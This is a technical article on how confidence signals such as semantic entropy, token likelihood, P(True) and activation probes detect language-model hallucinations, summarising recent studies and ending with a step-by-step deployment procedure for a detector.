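A hallucination detector uses confidence signals to decide whether to show an answer, check it or withhold it. Each signal misses a different kind of error, so the detector's success depends on which errors the model makes. It also depends on what counts as a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as an incorrect answer with no expression of doubt, which excludes "I don't know" and "I'm not sure, but maybe 1998". The paper reviewed 91 conference papers on hallucination and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

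### What each signal catches

The table shows how likelihood and agreement respond to three kinds of answer.

| Answer | Likelihood | Agreement and semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable guess, such as a different wrong date in each sample | Often low, so it may flag the error | Flag the error |
| Stable error, such as Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample | Often high, so it misses the error | Miss the error |
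| True answer in unusual wording, such as "myocardial infarction" | Often low, so it flags a true answer | Accept it if the grouping recognises synonyms |

Combining likelihood with agreement between samples helps when a answer is worded unusually. If likelihood is low but the samples agree in meaning, the wording is a plausible cause and the answer may be fine. When the model repeats the same wrong answer with high likelihood, both signals look reassuring, so combining them does not help. Only stated confidence, a probe or an outside source could then reveal the mistake.

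### How common stable errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as stable if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. On the science questions in SciQ, larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but the number of stable errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so stable errors made up a larger share of the total. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, so some of these errors might not be stable at a higher temperature.

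High-certainty errors also tend to recur on the same questions. Simhi and colleagues found that 10% to 40% of the errors they provoked were above their certainty cut-off, and they compared these errors after two different preambles. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a high-certainty error after either preamble had one after both, compared with 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors. Mistral's errors had higher certainty after chat training. About 20% of the base model's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's had at least 0.9. A cut-off chosen for the base model would therefore let through many more of the chat version's errors.

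### Detecting stable errors

Tan and colleagues tested several signals separately on stable and unstable errors. The table gives each signal's AUROC for distinguishing the errors from correct answers, averaged over four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Stable errors | Unstable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
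| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| That probe plus one on a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. A stable error has an entropy of about zero, and no correct answer can have less, so the AUROC cannot be much above 0.5. The same problem explains why Boubnovski Martell and colleagues found that agreement ranked errors backwards when no sample was right. The other results are more informative. Token probability was barely better than chance on stable errors, while P(True) and the probes still contained useful information. Some of the probes' information may have come from question difficulty, because the right and wrong answers came from different questions.

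For the last row, the researchers gave the question and answer to a second language model and trained another probe on its activations. Different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error.

Much of the benefit can come from the second model's greater knowledge. On Qwen2.5-7B's stable errors in SciQ, a probe on Qwen itself had an AUROC of 0.825, a probe on Llama 70B had 0.874, and the two together had 0.879. But even a probe on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which had an AUROC of only 0.813 alone, raised Qwen's from 0.825 to 0.845 when the two were combined, so the two probes must have caught some different errors.

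### Errors that rewording can correct

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, varying the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings. They call an error recoverable if at least one variation produces the right answer, and persistent if none does. They also call persistent errors confabulations, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for wrong answers that change with the random seed.

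With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were recoverable and 36% were persistent. In the other 2%, the model expressed uncertainty at least once and never gave the right answer. Adding an instruction that allowed the reply "I don't know" raised this last share to 32%, while 64% of errors were recoverable and 4% were persistent. Allowing that reply is therefore an easy way to reveal many gaps in a model's knowledge. But a single expression of uncertainty in any version was enough to reclassify an error, so the 32% does not measure how often the model would reply "I don't know" in normal use.

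Some errors may also have counted as recoverable because of lucky guesses. For the median recoverable question, only 17% of Gemma's rewordings and 13% of Llama's produced the right answer. If each guess had a 5% chance of being right, ten independent guesses would have a 40% chance of including at least one right answer.

If a model knows nothing about an event and names a different date each time, its error is persistent but not stable, and semantic entropy catches it easily. This may be why seven uncertainty-based detectors missed similar shares of persistent and recoverable errors (34% and 36%) when the prompts did not allow "I don't know". When the prompts allowed that answer, the detectors missed 50% of the remaining persistent errors. That figure is uncertain because it covers only 4% of all errors and the detectors' miss rates had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

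The detectors gave their highest average scores to cases where the model expressed uncertainty. If a benchmark counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, a detector can therefore do well on it by recognising refusals, which a simple text filter could also do.

### Doubtful wording and semantic entropy

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, tested whether combining semantic entropy with a measure of doubtful wording improves hallucination detection. They sampled several answers to each question and had a larger Llama model rate how much doubt the wording expressed, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scored higher than "Bournemouth". Unlike stated confidence, this score doesn't require the model to rate its own answer. The researchers expected a hallucination when the answers varied widely in meaning but sounded sure.

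They fitted a logistic regression on the average wording score and semantic entropy to predict whether the model had given a wrong answer, counting refusals as non-hallucinations. The table shows the AUROCs and the share of questions each model refused to answer.

| Model and questions | Refusals | Semantic entropy | Wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 5% | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
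| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Open | 9% | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 43% | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 2% | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| Mistral 7B, NQ-Open | 6% | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 15% | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 4% | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ-Open | 8% | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 37% | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

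Adding the wording score to semantic entropy raised the AUROC by 0.055 on average. The average gain over the better of the two signals in each row was only 0.018.

Refusals probably account for much of the larger figure. For each model, the gain over semantic entropy was greater on question sets with more refusals. A model that sometimes refuses a question and sometimes guesses has high semantic entropy, so entropy alone may flag a refusal as a hallucination, which the wording score corrects. Testing only the questions the model tried to answer would show whether doubtful wording also helps find errors.

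How refusals are counted can reverse what doubtful wording indicates. Doubt is a warning sign if refusals count as errors, but if they count as non-hallucinations, strong doubt often means that the model made no claim and so did not hallucinate.

Ji and colleagues also predicted both scores from the activations at the end of the question, which avoids sampling. For Llama, this lowered the combined AUROC from 0.797 to 0.735 on TriviaQA, from 0.660 to 0.572 on NQ-Open and from 0.757 to 0.748 on PopQA.

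When the detector flagged a likely hallucination, the researchers steered the model's activations towards wording that expressed more doubt. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of all responses, while correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4% and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Part of the effect was not specific to doubt, since steering in a random direction on PopQA also reduced confident wrong answers from 33.7% to 28.8%, while steering towards doubt reduced them to 21.6%.

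### Asking the model to check its answer

A hallucination detector can ask the model in a second call whether its answer is correct, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma 3 27B's trivia answers. Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. At the rejection rates given earlier, for every 1,000 answers it would reject about 78 of the 245 errors and 15 of the 755 correct answers. About 84% of its rejections would be justified, but about 167 errors would go undetected.

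Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own. Its sensitivity (*d*′, the separation between right and wrong answers in standard deviations) was 1.67 for its own answers, and ranged from 2.57 for plausible supplied answers to 5.08 for unrelated ones. This comparison favours the supplied answers, since a model's own errors are by definition the answers to which it assigned the highest probability.

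Stated confidence predicted Gemma's verdict, meaning whether it would reject the answer, much better than likelihood did. Adding stated confidence to likelihood raised the AUROC for the verdict from 0.668 to 0.832. Among wrong answers alone, likelihood was at chance (0.481), while stated confidence reached 0.737. A probe on the activations just after the answer reached 0.958. These figures don't measure how well the signals predict correctness, for which likelihood was slightly better than stated confidence.

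The researchers then asked Gemma for a second answer, which raised its accuracy to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had confirmed, and about a third of these changes produced the right answer. Likelihood, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict did not predict which changes would succeed. The probe predicted this weakly, with an AUROC of 0.614 on 856 cases. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.774, compared with 0.568 for the other signals. A probe like this might help a system decide whether to let the model try again or look the answer up.

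### Long answers and other tasks

In long answers, agreement among samples usually covers only the conclusion. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared agreement, stated confidence, P(True) and CCP on 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set to 2,403 on graduate-level science. Only agreement among ten samples was well calibrated. Stated confidence and P(True) were high for most answers, correct or not.

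CCP failed because it multiplies a score for every word. A response of 1,000 words that each score 0.99 scores only 0.00004 overall. This makes the scores poorly calibrated, but they could still rank answers usefully. Müller and colleagues focused on calibration and did not use AUROC to judge the methods, so their results do not show which signal detects errors best. They also measured agreement on the final answer, which does not detect a false statement in the reasoning if the conclusion stays the same.

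The benchmark by Agnimo and colleagues tested hallucination detection directly. One of its scores, based on contradictions among samples, had an AUROC of 0.74 for short answers and 0.64 for long ones, but did worse than chance (0.40) on the supplied-document task. The scores' rankings barely carried over between tasks. They carried over better between models for short and long answers (Kendall's tau of 0.66 and 0.71), but less well for supplied documents (0.34) and questions about nonexistent things (0.30).

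Length by itself also predicted unsupported statements well on the supplied-document task. Within groups of similar length, product likelihood and CCP still detected Mistral's unsupported statements (AUROC 0.64 to 0.75), but for both Llama models they were near or below chance. Developers therefore have to repeat the length control for the model they use.

Three of the best scores, product likelihood, CCP and the hybrid of likelihood and sample similarity, also had rank correlations of at least 0.78 with one another. Combining them may therefore bring little improvement, although Agnimo and colleagues did not test combinations.

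### What a gain is worth

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and its detector flags 20% of the correct ones. The table shows what changes if the detector catches 70% of the errors instead of 60%.

| | 60% detected | 70% detected |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 120 | 140 |
| Correct answers flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 43% | 47% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 11.1% | 8.6% |

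The better detector catches 20 more errors than the other, but more than half of its flags are still false alarms. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, it would catch five more errors than the other detector, and 16% of its flags would be correct, compared with 14% for the other.

If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, this improvement corresponds to a rise in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.83. Del and colleagues found a gain of about this size outside mathematics when they combined stated confidence with agreement between two samples. In Ji and colleagues' results, the average gain over the better single signal was 0.018, which would mean catching only about seven more of the 200 errors.

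### Signals available through commercial interfaces

Stated confidence, agreement and the discrete version of semantic entropy require only an interface that returns text. A developer can also use such an interface to approximate P(True) by asking the model several times whether the answer is true and counting how many replies are "true".

Likelihood requires token probabilities, and CCP also requires the probabilities of alternative tokens. Whether a commercial interface provides them depends on the provider and model. For example, Kumaran obtained option probabilities for GPT-4o but had token probabilities in only seven of the 16 settings with reasoning models. A developer should therefore check the current documentation before building a detector around these scores.

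Training a probe requires access to a model's hidden states, which usually means the model's weights must be downloadable. A developer using a closed model can give the questions and the closed model's answers to an open model, then train a probe on the open model's activations. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this can work well, but the probe reflects the open model's evaluation of the answer rather than the closed model's.

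### A deployment procedure

1. Define the error. Decide whether refusals, partly correct answers and true statements without support in the source count as errors. Keep refusals as a separate category so that they cannot inflate the results.

2. Collect answers from the system in use, with its actual model version, prompt, sampling settings and mix of questions, and have people label them. Several hundred errors may be necessary. With 200, a measured detection rate of 60% has a 95% margin of about 7 percentage points. Comparing two detectors on the same answers is more precise. If the new one catches 30 errors that the old one missed and misses 10 that the old one caught, the net gain is 20, with an interval of roughly 8 to 32.

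3. Fit a cheap baseline. Use answer length, question type and any available token probabilities, then add agreement if the budget allows repeated samples.

4. Add one signal at a time and measure the gain on held-out questions. Keep the signal only if it still helps among answers of similar length and questions of similar difficulty. Compare it with spending the same money on more samples or on a check by another model.

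5. Set the threshold on separate data, under the deployed prompt. The same answer can have a very different likelihood under another prompt, as Kim and Kang found. If the combined score is a calibrated probability of error, the best threshold is the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed error. When a missed error costs ten times as much as a check, the system should flag every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

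6. Choose what happens to flagged answers. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they had flagged but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors, so looking the answer up is the better choice when rewording fails.

7. After launch, have people check a random sample of the accepted answers as well as the flagged ones, because stable errors will mostly be among those the detector accepted. Refit the detector and reset its threshold whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes.
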